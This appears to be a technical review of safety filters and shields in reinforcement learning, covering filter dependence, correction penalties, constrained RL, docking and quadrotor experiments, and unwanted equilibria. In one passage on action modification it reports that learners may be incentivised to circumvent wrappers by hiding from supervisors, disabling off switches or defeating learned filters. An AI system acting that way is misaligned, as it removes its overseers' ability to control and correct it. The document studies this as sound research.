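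The first row shows why "does not by itself" is more accurate than "cannot". The pendulum policy that TD3 trained with an unmodified filter and no penalty needed almost no corrections. The task reward favours staying upright, and the safe set is centred on the upright position, so learning the task also taught the policy to propose safe actions. Adding the penalty could hardly reduce the corrections further, and it lowered the reward. Without the penalty, A2C did not find such a policy on the same task.

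In the navigation task, the A2C policy needed more corrections with the penalty than without it. An obstacle always stands between the robot and its goal, so the best route passes close to the obstacle, and reaching the goal conflicts with avoiding corrections. The penalty increases with the size of a correction, so individual corrections may have become smaller, which the count would not show. But the reward also fell sharply.

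The weight w on the correction penalty is difficult to choose. For the pendulum with A2C, raising w from 0.5 to 2 increased the average number of corrections from 0.5 to 38.7 and lowered the reward from −24.6 to −156.4. The penalty only changes which policies score well, so it does not guarantee that the final proposals will be safe.

Unmodified TD3 often failed to converge with projection layers, and it did clearly worse than with an external filter on every task except the pendulum. The added loss terms largely fixed this, and on each task at least one of the improved versions matched or beat the external filter with a penalty. Training took 3 to 12 times as long.

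All these tests kept the filter on, so they measure what a policy proposes in states that a filtered system visits. That is not enough to predict what the policy would do without the filter.

### Signals that get through without a penalty

The flatness that Markgraf and colleagues describe applies to a perfect critic. A real critic is a smooth curve fitted to limited data, so it may slope slightly where the true value is flat. They suggest this is why training suffered less with an external filter than with a projection layer, whose slope is exactly zero.

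Random exploration also provides some signal. Suppose that at 15 metres the policy draws its proposals from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². About one proposal in 15 falls below −2.5. The filter executes these unchanged, so the algorithm can compare their results with that of −2.5. If the mean is +2, only about three proposals in a million fall that low, so the signal is weakest for the policies that are furthest from safe.

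In both cases, the signal comes from the task reward. The update moves the proposals towards the safe set if braking harder than −2.5 leads to a higher total reward, and further away if it only delays the delivery.

The third premise is also less accurate for wrappers that don't choose the closest safe action. A latched Simplex system may stop the cart after a rejected proposal, which delays the delivery. All rejected proposals still earn the same reward, but it is lower than the reward for a slightly gentler proposal that the monitor would have accepted. A learner that sometimes makes an acceptable proposal can discover this difference, which acts as a rough correction penalty.

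A learner can also adjust to corrections that happen later. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method that trains a task policy together with a learned filter, without adding a safety term to the task reward. The policy can still adapt to the filter's interventions because it experiences their effects on the task during training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports the same mechanism for robot policies in a competitive game. The policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides, but the method depends on using the same filter in training and in operation. In contrast, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) cites earlier control studies in which policies designed without regard to a filter repeatedly attempted unsafe actions.

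This adaptation shows that a wrapper can affect a learner during training, but the learner is adapting to the filtered system. It learns to avoid overrides that reduce its reward, and it may learn to rely on overrides that make its task easier, as the cart that always accelerates does.

A wrapper also limits what the learner experiences. With a sound wrapper, the training data contain no crashes and no states from which a crash is certain. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that this often speeds up learning, but that exploring unsafe states can help a learner generalize and understand its task. The critic of a fully protected cart has no examples of what happens at 8 metres and 10 m/s, so it has to extrapolate its estimates there. The wrapper therefore affects what the learner encodes, and may leave it less prepared for danger than an unprotected learner.

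### Which action the algorithm records

When the proposed and executed actions differ, the designer has to choose which one to store in the training data. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends linking the reward to the executed action, because otherwise a post-shield breaks the connection between an action and its result.

In the grid version of the cart's track, for example, the shield forbids accelerating when the cart is two cells from the wall and moving at speed 1. Suppose the learner loses a point at every step, keeps a table of estimated values that all start at zero, and usually proposes the action with the highest estimate. If the software records the proposed action, the estimate for "accelerate" ends up equal to the estimate for whatever the shield does instead, such as "slow down". If the software records the executed action, the estimates for "slow down" and "hold"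 become negative as the learner tries them, but the estimate for "accelerate" stays at zero because the shield always blocks it. The learner then proposes accelerating whenever it picks the action with the highest estimate.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analyse the question more generally. They extend the usual model of reinforcement learning with a rule that gives the probability of each executed action, depending on the state and the policy, and then examine what different algorithms converge to.

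Q-learning, a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action, looks for values that satisfy

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where a is the executed action. The modification rule does not appear in this equation. Langlois and Everitt prove that the solution is the best policy for an environment in which nothing modifies the actions. In the long run, such a learner ignores its wrapper.

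This does not make the learner reckless. If the reward penalizes crashes heavily enough, the best policy for a cart without a shield is to brake in time. But to learn that policy reliably, Q-learning has to try every action in every state repeatedly, and a strict shield prevents the trials that would reveal the penalty for crashing, so the learner in the example never gets an estimate of the value of accelerating.

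By contrast, methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward converge to the best policy for the wrapped system, so they take the wrapper into account. Langlois and Everitt warn that this gives the learner an incentive to get around the wrapper. The learner may prefer actions that do not trigger the constraint, which can be what the engineers want. It may also steer towards states where the constraint is weaker, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. They cite an earlier experiment in which a learner found inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

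A third algorithm, Sarsa, updates each estimate using the next action instead of the best one. Its estimates describe the wrapped system if that action is the one the machine executed, but they don't account for the wrapper if it is the one the policy chose.

Langlois and Everitt see advantages in a learner that ignores modifications to its actions, because it has no reason to circumvent them and does not come to rely on interventions that will be absent later. Engineers who want the wrapper to improve the learner need one that learns from the modifications. Because the same wrapper can affect different learners differently, a claim about what a learner learns from a wrapper has to specify the learning algorithm and the data it records.

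For stochastic policies trained with policy gradients, Markgraf and colleagues use an earlier result by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that the gradient estimate remains unbiased if the algorithm adjusts the probability of the proposed action according to how well the executed one turned out. Adjusting the probability of the executed action instead would make the policy more likely to propose corrections that worked well, but the algorithm would no longer be estimating the gradient of the expected reward.

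Pre-shields avoid the mismatch, because the learner chooses only from permitted actions. Software usually does this by masking, which sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and rescales the others:

P(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s) for permitted actions,

where Z(s) is the total probability that the policy gave to permitted actions. Suppose the unmasked policy gives 20 per cent to "slow down", 20 per cent to "hold" and 60 per cent to "accelerate". With "accelerate" masked, the other two get 50 per cent each.

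A policy network typically computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The score of a masked action has no effect on the masked probabilities, so its gradient is zero. Training on the other actions may still change this score, because the actions share most of the network's parameters, but it does not specifically lower it. If someone removes the mask, the policy may still accelerate 60 per cent of the time.

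### Constrained reinforcement learning

Correction penalties need a weight that someone has to choose. Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts such a weight automatically. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard form. Besides the reward, each action incurs a cost, and the algorithm solves

maximize J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ C,

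where J_c is the expected total cost and C is the permitted limit. A common method moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier λ, which acts as the price of each unit of cost:

maximize J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − C).

After each round of training, the algorithm updates the price by

λ ← λ + η(J_c(π) − C),

where η is a step size and λ cannot fall below zero. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

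Suppose the engineers allow one crash in 10,000 runs. As in the earlier example, driving harder gains one point per run but causes a crash once in 2,000 runs. With a penalty of 1,000 points per crash, hard driving still scores higher on average than careful driving. Its crash rate is 0.0004 above the limit, so with a step size of 100,000 the penalty rises by 40 points each round. After 25 rounds it reaches 2,000 points, and the two ways of driving score the same on average. Any further increase makes careful driving better. The crashes then stop, and the penalty falls by 10 points each round until hard driving scores higher again.

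The best solution that meets the limit is to drive hard in one run out of five, which gives exactly one crash in 10,000 runs. Kushwaha and colleagues note that optimal policies for constrained problems may have to be random. The method is guaranteed to find the optimum only under certain mathematical conditions, and the guarantee then applies to an average, so the policy in the example meets its constraint while taking a known risk of crashing.

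Unlike a wrapper, constrained training changes the learner's parameters, because the cost is part of the objective. Its weakness is in enforcing constraints that must hold at every step, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe as challenging for learning. They say that engineers often enforce such constraints with external mechanisms such as safety filters.

Engineers who combine the two methods need to choose the cost carefully, because the cart never crashes behind a sound wrapper. If the algorithm counts only crashes, the measured cost is always zero, λ falls to zero, and the constraint has no effect on the learner. If it counts corrections instead, the cost reflects what the policy proposes, and the constraint becomes a correction penalty whose weight the algorithm adjusts automatically.

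### Training directly on the proposals

Other methods apply a safety loss to the policy's proposals, so the signal does not have to pass through the reward. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, contrast this with shielding, which pairs an unconstrained learner with a separate shield. In the methods they survey, a program trains a barrier function and a policy together. One part of the loss measures how far each proposal breaks the barrier condition:

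loss = average over sampled states of max(0, −dh/dt − αh).

For the cart at 15 metres with α = 1, the loss is 3 for a proposal of −1, 9 for +2, 13 for +4 and zero for −2.5. Each update therefore pushes a proposal that is outside the permitted range towards it. Because the barrier function is a neural network, the loss also needs terms that train the function to be negative in states that break a safety rule and non-negative in states sampled from a forward-invariant set inside the constraint set.

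The loss is computed only on the sampled states, and training may not reduce it to zero. In comparing methods, Garg and colleagues credit shielding with safety guarantees in both theory and practice, and jointly learned barrier functions with guarantees in theory only.

Cao and Borrelli train a policy with a filter, then run the policy without the filter. The policy learns by imitating recorded examples of what to do in each state, and these examples may be unsafe. Training alternates between two kinds of update. The first moves the policy's actions towards the examples. The second, repeated several times, computes the filter's corrected action for each training state and moves the policy's action towards it. If the policy proposed +2 for the cart at 15 metres, the target would be −2.5.

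They prove that if each safety step shrinks the remaining distance to the targets by at least a fixed fraction, the distance falls geometrically. If that fraction is a tenth, 10 steps leave about 35 per cent of the distance and 44 steps leave about 1 per cent. The number of safety steps therefore needs to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training rounds.

If the program keeps the targets fixed instead of recomputing them after every safety step, the network has to output exactly −2.5 in this state and the exact target action in every other training state. A network of limited size may be unable to do this, and training can stall with some actions still unsafe. If the program recomputes the targets, any safe action is enough. Once the network outputs −2.6, for example, the filter makes no correction, so the safety step stops pushing the output toward −2.5.

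Under these conditions, the policy's actions in the training states come closer and closer to satisfying the constraints. The proof does not cover other states, and a moving car will encounter many of them.

Cao and Borrelli tested the method on an autonomous racing task. Ordinary imitation broke the constraints in 15 per cent of episodes. With a large enough weight on the safety steps, their policy broke them in 1 per cent and matched the lap times of ordinary imitation. Adding a penalty to the training loss instead, at its best weight, led to about six times as many violations as their policy.

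They also report that the conditions of their proof did not hold in this task, because only a few training states needed corrections. They attribute the improvement to the data that the policy collected during training. The result is therefore evidence that corrections can make the unfiltered policy much safer, but the proof does not explain the improvement. The unfiltered policy also lacks the guarantee that the filter would have given, since it still broke the constraints in one episode in a hundred.

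## Experiments that take the safety filter away

Markgraf and colleagues counted how often a filter had to correct a trained policy, but they kept the filter on throughout. A more direct test is to train a policy with a filter, freeze its parameters, and run it with and without the filter. The policy shows filter dependence if it acts safely with the filter but unsafely without it.

### How to read the test

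Suppose a cart policy trained with a safety filter completes 95 per cent of its deliveries with the filter on and 30 per cent with it off. The 65-point drop can't be attributed to the training alone, because a filter also prevents failures in policies that never trained with one. The experiment therefore also needs to test a policy trained without a filter, once with the filter on and once with it off.

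If the second policy scores 70 per cent with the filter and 30 per cent without it, the filter hides more faults in the first policy, but the two perform equally poorly on their own. Training with the filter then neither taught the learner anything about safety nor harmed it. If the second policy scores 60 per cent on its own, training with the filter left the learner worse off.

The test measures what a policy proposes and where its proposals lead. It can't show what the network encodes or what goal, if any, the network has acquired, since a policy may drive gently only to save energy. A failure is also ambiguous. A policy that brakes slightly late needs only small corrections while the filter is on. Without the filter, the cart soon reaches states that were missing from the policy's training data, where its proposals may be arbitrary.

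None of the studies below examined the networks' internals to tell these cases apart. They all concern small control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum or flying a drone along a fixed path.

### Docking a spacecraft

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues ran the large early study, *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022). They trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were to keep a pendulum upright and to dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions.

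The experiments used two learning algorithms, PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learns only from data that the current policy has just collected, and SAC (soft actor-critic), which also reuses older data. The docking experiments compared explicit and implicit versions of two wrappers, a Simplex switch and a barrier filter.

The spacecraft starts at rest, 100 to 150 metres from its target. It succeeds if it comes within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 m/s. The wrapper enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft approaches, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres.

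The table gives the percentage of successful dockings in two dimensions for policies trained with PPO. Each cell shows the result with the filter on, then with it off. Each number covers ten policies with 100 attempts each.

| Training | Explicit Simplex | Implicit Simplex | Explicit barrier | Implicit barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60 / 47 | 73 / 27 | 61 / 37 | 49 / 20 |
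| No filter, penalty for speeding | 67 / 68 | 91 / 93 | 68 / 69 | 78 / 76 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85 / 83 | 92 / 34 | 96 / 23 | 96 / 19 |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 88 / 89 | 73 / 46 | 93 / 80 | 95 / 77 |
| Filter, executed action recorded | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The largest drops are in the third row. Policies trained behind a barrier filter, with no penalty for interventions, docked in 96 per cent of attempts with the filter on and in about 20 per cent with it removed. Penalizing interventions during training reduced the drop to less than 20 percentage points.

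Hamilton and colleagues conclude that policies sometimes become dependent on a filter, but only if they trained with one, and that the random seed partly determines whether this happens. But the first row also shows drops for policies trained without a filter. With the implicit Simplex filter, the drop was 58 points for the filter-trained policies and 47 points for the others. The barrier filters give stronger evidence that training with a filter added to the drop, since the filter-trained policies fell by more than 70 points and the others by less than 30.

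Chance also had a large effect. The second numbers in the first row all come from policies that trained and flew without a filter, so the type of filter should make no difference, yet they range from 20 to 47 per cent. This variation makes it hard to rank the four filters, or to tell whether training with a filter left the policies any worse on their own than training without one.

The success rate also does not measure how fast the craft flew. With the filter off, policies from the third row broke the speed limit in 67 to 93 per cent of their steps, depending on which filter they had trained with. Those trained with a barrier filter and a penalty for interventions docked in nearly 80 per cent of attempts, but exceeded the limit for about 150 steps per attempt. The policies that trained without a filter and lost points for speeding broke the limit in about one step per attempt.

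Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit Simplex filter as the least likely to create dependence, because removing it hardly changed the success rate. Without it, the policies trained without a penalty were speeding in 155 of 230 steps on average. With it, their average return was −22.5, a score that only the deductions for speeding were large enough to produce. The filter therefore seems not to have enforced the speed limit fully. If so, the small drop in success rate is weak evidence about dependence.

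In the bottom row, the software recorded the executed action as if the policy had chosen it, and PPO learned almost nothing about docking. In the pendulum task, the same set-up produced the only clear case of dependence on the filter. The pendulum stayed up for all 200 steps with the filter, but for an average of only 65 without it. The other PPO policies kept it up for all 200 steps with or without the filter. These results fit the earlier point that PPO-style updates should adjust the probability of the proposed action.

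In the three-dimensional docking task, policies trained without a filter but with a penalty for speeding docked in 80 per cent of attempts when run without a filter. With the implicit barrier filter, which intervened at every step, they docked in only 3 per cent. Adding a filter can therefore reduce performance, as can removing one.

Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the safety filter was more common with PPO than with SAC. The docking results can't confirm or refute this, because in the two-dimensional task no group of SAC policies docked in more than 6 per cent of attempts. The task's designers had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind.

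They conclude more broadly that a well-designed reward generally matters more than keeping exploration safe. The results support this for the rewards they tested, but the penalty for speeding (at least 0.1 points per step) was much larger than the penalty for an intervention (0.001). A larger intervention penalty might have narrowed the gap, and they left the effect of its size to future work.

### Flying a figure of eight

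The size of the penalty is central to a later study, *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024). The study used PPO to train policies to fly a small simulated quadrotor along a figure of eight. The drone's permitted area was 5 per cent smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly, as the task reward encouraged, would break the constraints.

One study combined three changes to training. A predictive safety filter checked every action, the reward included a penalty for the filter's corrections, and each run started from a state in which the filter could find a safe plan. Each version was trained five times and tested from 100 starting states.

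*Safety Filtering While Training* reports the results below. Returns exclude all penalties and have a maximum of 250. The fourth column measures how abruptly the motor commands changed during tests with the filter on. The last column gives the percentage of training steps that broke a constraint.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without | Abruptness | Training violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
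| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No filter, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
| All three changes, weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| All three changes, weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| All three changes, weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

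The few remaining violations during training happened because the researchers had softened the filter's constraints. During tests with the filter, no policy violated a constraint.

A weight of 1 produced the best policy with the filter on, but without the filter that policy was among the worst, and its return fell from 214.1 to 31.2. Raising the weight to 10 lowered the return with the filter on by only about 3 points, and removing the filter no longer reduced the average return. However, returns varied widely without the filter, with a standard deviation of 50 points, compared with 14 when it was on.

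A policy can maintain its return after its safety filter is removed and still be unsafe. Every version broke the constraints without the filter, although larger correction penalties led to fewer violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise keeping the filter even after training with such a penalty.

Conversely, policies trained without a filter earned lower returns when the researchers added one. For the version without a penalty, the return fell from 222.1 to 200.2. Such a policy may repeatedly choose actions that would cross a boundary, which the filter then blocks. This makes the motion jerky, an effect engineers call chattering. On the cart, the policy would accelerate each time the filter released the brake.

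Filtered training with a weight of 1 reduced the abruptness of the commands from 16.4 to 7.5, and larger weights reduced it further. But a penalty of 1 for actual violations reduced it to 3.2 without any filter in training, so smoother control does not require filtered training. The filter's advantage was letting the policy learn with almost no violations.

Filtered training also needed less experience. In the main comparison, each training step took five times as long as in ordinary training, but the policies reached 80 per cent of their final return ten times sooner. *Safety Filtering While Training* attributes much of the faster learning to the safe starting states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* used different filters and tasks, and also found that filtered training performed as well as or better than unconstrained training on the task.

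Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a simpler figure of eight with a real quadrotor, using policies trained in simulation. The unpenalized policy scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, and the filter-trained policy with a weight of 1 scored 316.1. A policy trained without a filter but with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and its commands were smoother. The filter was active during these flights, so the results confirm that a policy can adapt to its filter on real hardware but do not measure how the policies perform without it.

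### Separating the filter from the reward

Both studies suggest that penalties matter more than the filter for how a policy behaves once the filter is removed. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested the penalties and the filter separately. In its main simulation, a point robot that controlled its velocity directly had to cross a flat area to a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

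They trained one policy with a barrier filter, one with an added safety reward, one with both and one with neither. In the notation used for the cart, the safety reward is proportional to

min(dh/dt + αh, 0) + exp(−‖u − u′‖²/σ²) − 1,

where u is the proposed action, u′ is the filter's correction of it, and dh/dt is the rate that the proposal would cause. The first term penalizes proposals that break the barrier condition. The rest is a correction penalty that can never exceed 1 before weighting. With σ = 0.5, a correction of 0.5 costs about 0.63.

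Even the reward-only policy learned from the filter's calculations. The program computed how the filter would correct each proposed action and adjusted the reward accordingly, but executed the action unchanged.

The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random test environments. Yang and colleagues tested the first two policies only without a filter.

| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
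|---|---|---|
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The filter-only policy is the clearest case of filter dependence in these studies. It was almost as good as the best policy when its filter was on, but without the filter it did worse than the policy trained with no protection. One likely reason is that the unprotected policy collided during training and could learn from the collision penalty in the ordinary task reward, while the filter kept the filter-only policy from experiencing that penalty.

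The combined method largely avoided the problem, but the safety reward appears to account for most of the improvement. Adding the filter to training with that reward raised unfiltered success by only 0.8 percentage points, or eight test environments in 1,000, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The filter still prevented violations during training and sped up learning.

The filter may have contributed more when random disturbances to the robot's velocity made its motion less predictable. In these tests, run without a filter, the combined policy succeeded 91.7 per cent of the time and the reward-only policy 87.6 per cent. Yang and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated training runs, so it is unclear how reliably another pair of policies would show the same gap.

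The paper describes its method as making the policy internalize the safety constraint. The policy's proposals became much safer, but the results do not show how its network represents the constraint. Without the filter, the policy still failed in about 7 per cent of tests, compared with 1 per cent with the filter on.

Filtered training may even make some proposals less safe. *FAITH*, which trains a policy and a learned filter together, performed its task better but slightly less safely when the policy trained through the filter. The suggested explanation is that the policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the training data and made it harder to learn a good filter.

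Yang and colleagues also applied the combined method to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained its walking policies in simulation and ran them on the robot without a safety filter. In one test, the robot received commands to walk into obstacles, which it located with a camera. It avoided them by changing its speed and direction.

For stairs, the barrier function measured the distance between the moving foot and the next riser, the vertical face of a step. The robot had no camera view of the steps and relied on sensing its own movements. It climbed 30-centimetre steps, but with a policy trained without the filter and safety reward, it caught its feet on them and stumbled. It also climbed lower concrete stairs outdoors.

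These trials show that a policy trained this way can avoid some hazards on a complex machine without a filter. They were demonstrations without success rates, so we can't tell from them how often the robot would fail. Yang and colleagues also did not test a filter-only policy on the robot, so we don't know how much the filter and the reward each contributed there.

### Policies that rarely trigger the filter

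In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) removed run time assurance from training instead of from a finished policy. They trained policies to choose both a command and how long to hold it before measuring the state again. Longer intervals reduce communication and computing but leave the system uncorrected for longer.

The main reward came from a Lyapunov function, a measure of how far the system is from its resting state. The run time assurance predicted the state at the end of each chosen interval. If the predicted state broke a limit, a backup controller took over for the shortest possible interval, and the learner lost 100 points.

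With both the override and the penalty disabled, the learned policies had to measure more often. The average interval between measurements fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. A metric of how far the quadrotor strayed sideways tripled. Each result averages three training runs.

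Haroon and colleagues conclude that the Lyapunov reward alone cannot replace run time assurance. Their experiment supports this, but it removed the override and the penalty together, so it does not show which of them mattered. It also appears to compare policies trained with the mechanism to policies trained without it, so it does not measure how much a policy trained with the filter depends on it.

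A better indication is how often the finished policies triggered the override. The best policies trained with DQN, an algorithm related to Q-learning, triggered it in 0.37 per cent of steps with the pendulum, 0.04 per cent with the cart and 1.96 per cent with the quadrotor. Policies trained with SAC never triggered it in tests on these systems, although each SAC result came from a single training run. Every action executed in the SAC tests was therefore the policy's own proposal, so the runs would have gone identically without the filter, and the SAC policies did not depend on it under the tested conditions.

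This is further evidence that a learner can become safe behind a wrapper, but it again involves a penalty, and a large one. The result also complicates the comparison between algorithms. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO benefited more than SAC from training with run time assurance, while in this study PPO either settled on the shortest interval or kept triggering the override. Haroon and colleagues suggest that algorithms that reuse old data can learn more easily from rare, heavy penalties.

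They also replaced the override with a soft penalty whose weight adjusted automatically, as in constrained reinforcement learning. The best DQN policies then broke the angle limit in about 8 per cent of steps with the pendulum and 35 per cent with the quadrotor, but almost never with the cart. Policies trained with the override had no such violations, but the override was still active during their test. On a more complex quadrotor with twelve state variables, SAC with the soft penalty had no violations either, so it learned to propose safe actions in that task without an override.

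The low intervention rates depended on the test conditions. When Haroon and colleagues made the cart and pole 30 per cent lighter than in training, the override intervened in about 14 per cent of steps, up from almost none. Every run still finished safely with the override on. Varying the mass by up to 40 per cent during training removed this sensitivity with almost no loss in normal performance.

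## Safety without stability

The policies in these experiments counted as safe when they kept the machine within its limits. Control engineers usually also want stability. A system is safe if it never leaves a given set of states, and stable if it stays near a desired state and returns there after a disturbance. A cart that stays halfway along the track forever is safe even though it never reaches the shelf, while one that overshoots and hits the wall before settling at the shelf is unsafe.

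### Three meanings of stability

In work on learned controllers, the word can refer to the controlled system, the training process or the network's output.

Schoellig and colleagues give the standard definitions for the controlled system. An equilibrium is a state the system stays in if nothing disturbs it. It is stable if a system that starts nearby stays nearby, and asymptotically stable if the distance also shrinks to zero. Under constant disturbances, engineers can usually expect only that the system ends up within a distance of the equilibrium that depends on how large the disturbances are. This weaker property is called input-to-state stability.

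Lyapunov's method proves stability without computing the system's paths. Engineers look for a function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If V never rises along any path, the equilibrium is stable. If V falls everywhere except at the equilibrium, it is asymptotically stable. For example, take a robot on a flat floor that moves at whatever velocity its policy commands. Its position is (x, y), in metres from its target, and the policy commands (−x, −y), which points straight at the target. With V = x² + y²,

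dV/dt = 2x(−x) + 2y(−y) = −2V,

so the robot approaches the target from any starting point.

A training process is stable if its updates settle on a policy instead of fluctuating or making the policy worse. A network's output is stable in the third sense if small changes of input cause only small changes of output. Engineers measure this with a Lipschitz constant L, a number for which

‖π(a) − π(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖

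holds for any two inputs a and b.

A policy can have one of these properties without the others. The commands (−x, −y) and (x, y) are equally sensitive to their inputs (L = 1), but the second drives the robot away from its target at increasing speed. Training with a badly designed reward could settle on the second policy without fluctuating.

### How a safe filter can stop a robot

Now a disc-shaped obstacle of radius 1 metre sits on the floor, centred at (3, 0), and the robot approaches from the right along the line y = 0. A barrier filter protects the disc with h = (x − 3)² + y² − 1. At (4, 0), on the edge of the disc, the policy commands (−4, 0). The filter permits no motion into the disc, so it substitutes the closest permitted command, (0, 0). The robot stops safely 4 metres from its target and stays there, because every later step repeats the same calculation.

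In this case a sideways nudge frees the robot. On the edge, the filter removes only the part of the command that points into the disc. If φ is the robot's angle around the disc's centre, measured from (4, 0), the rest of the command moves it along the edge at the rate

dφ/dt = 3 sin φ.

This is zero at φ = 0 and pushes the robot further away on either side. After a nudge of 1 centimetre, the robot takes about 1.9 seconds to slide around to where its path to the target is clear. A point like (4, 0) that attracts the robot from some directions and repels it in others is called a saddle.

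A different policy turns the saddle into a trap. If the policy commands (−x, −6y), it corrects sideways errors six times as strongly. Without an obstacle it still reaches the target from everywhere, but on the edge of the disc the rate becomes

dφ/dt = sin φ (3 − 5 cos φ),

which is negative for small positive angles. After a small nudge, the robot slides back to (4, 0). To escape, it would have to get past (3.6, 0.8) or (3.6, −0.8), where the rate changes sign. The policy also steers robots into the trap. Without the filter, a robot that started at (8, 5) would be only 8 centimetres off the line y = 0 by the time x fell to 4.

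Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, study such unwanted equilibria in general. They start with a controller that would reach its target from anywhere without the filter. They prove that the filter can create unwanted equilibria only on the edge of the safe set, where its correction exactly cancels the motion. For the robot, this requires

command = δ∇h, with δ < 0,

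meaning that the command points straight into the obstacle. At (4, 0), the command is (−4, 0) and ∇h is (2, 0), so δ is −2. At (2, 0), on the far side of the disc, δ is +1 and the robot drives away freely. The parameter α does not appear in this condition, so a more permissive or more cautious α cannot remove the stop.

They also prove a counting rule for a single bounded obstacle in the plane, assuming that every unwanted equilibrium is either a saddle or a trap. There is always one more saddle than traps, so the number of unwanted equilibria is odd, and at least one exists whatever the controller. If there is only one, it is a saddle, as with the command (−x, −y). The command (−x, −6y) produces three, a trap between two saddles. Mestres and colleagues also give an example of a single obstacle with a more complicated shape for which every stabilizing controller produces traps.

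### Endless loops and runaway paths

A filtered system can also keep moving forever without reaching its target. In two dimensions, a large enough α rules out limit cycles, which are closed loops that the system repeats forever. Mestres and colleagues show that they can occur in three dimensions. In their example, the obstacle is a ball of radius 1 centred 2 units from the target, and the unfiltered system spirals in towards the target. The filtered system can circle on the surface of the ball forever, completing a lap about every 6.3 units of time. This loop is unstable, like a saddle, so a small push along the surface moves the system off it, but a push to one side leads the system into a trap.

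The state can even grow without limit. Consider a reactor that heats itself. Let T be its excess temperature and q its heating relative to normal, with negative values for cooling. The temperature changes at the rate

dT/dt = T + q,

and the controller decides how fast q changes. The only safety rule is q ≥ −1, which limits the cooling. If T starts at 2, it rises at a rate of at least 1 and keeps rising faster. A filter can enforce the rule perfectly while the reactor overheats.

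No controller that obeys the rule could prevent this, so the problem is the incomplete rule, not the filter. If the rule also capped the temperature, this starting state would lie outside the safe set. Mestres and colleagues prove that for every linear system with fewer independent commands than state variables, some safe set has this effect. They also show that if the edge of the safe set is bounded, as it is around a single obstacle, engineers can choose α large enough to keep all paths from a given bounded region bounded.

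### Tuning the controller and the filter together

Changing α cannot remove the trap at (4, 0), but changing how the filter weights its corrections can. The filter normally counts equal changes to the forward and sideways commands as equally large, but engineers can give them different weights. If sideways changes count only a sixth as much, the filter steers more and brakes less. Close to (4, 0), it adds a sideways command of about 24y instead of 4y. This outweighs the policy's own sideways command of −6y, so the robot slides away from the line instead of back towards it, and the trap becomes a saddle.

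*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) automates this tuning. The method adjusts a linear controller u = −Kx, the filter's weights and α together. It simulates the filtered system from 512 random starting points, scores each run by the squared distance from the target, both along the way and at the end, and then changes all the parameters in the direction that improves the average score. Every update must also satisfy a Lyapunov condition on the controller. Chen and colleagues prove that if the first controller is stable without the filter, every later one is too, provided the functions involved are smooth and the steps are small enough.

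They tested the method on a robot like the one above:

| Setting | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Round safe area | one trap, one other unwanted equilibrium | none observed |
| One round obstacle | one trap | no trap, apparently one unstable equilibrium |
| Five elliptical obstacles in a box | three traps, one unstable equilibrium | only unstable equilibria |

After training, every simulated run stayed safe and reached the target, but the proof covers only the controller without its filter. The evidence that the traps disappeared comes from the simulated runs, so a small trap between the sampled starting points could have gone unnoticed. The experiments also used linear controllers in the plane, which are much simpler than neural policies.

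The filter's safety guarantee therefore holds whatever policy the learner produces, but stability still depends on the policy. The same filter lets the robot escape under the command (−x, −y) and traps it under (−x, −6y), so engineers who retrain a policy have to check again whether the filtered system reaches its target.

### Chattering

Chattering, in which a policy keeps pushing towards a boundary and its filter keeps pushing back, does not occur at every boundary. A cart that brakes fully on the edge of its safe set moves along the edge until it stops. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) explains that a switching controller need not chatter if there are no disturbances, or if they are always as harmful as possible. A disturbance that is sometimes milder can make the controller switch back and forth.

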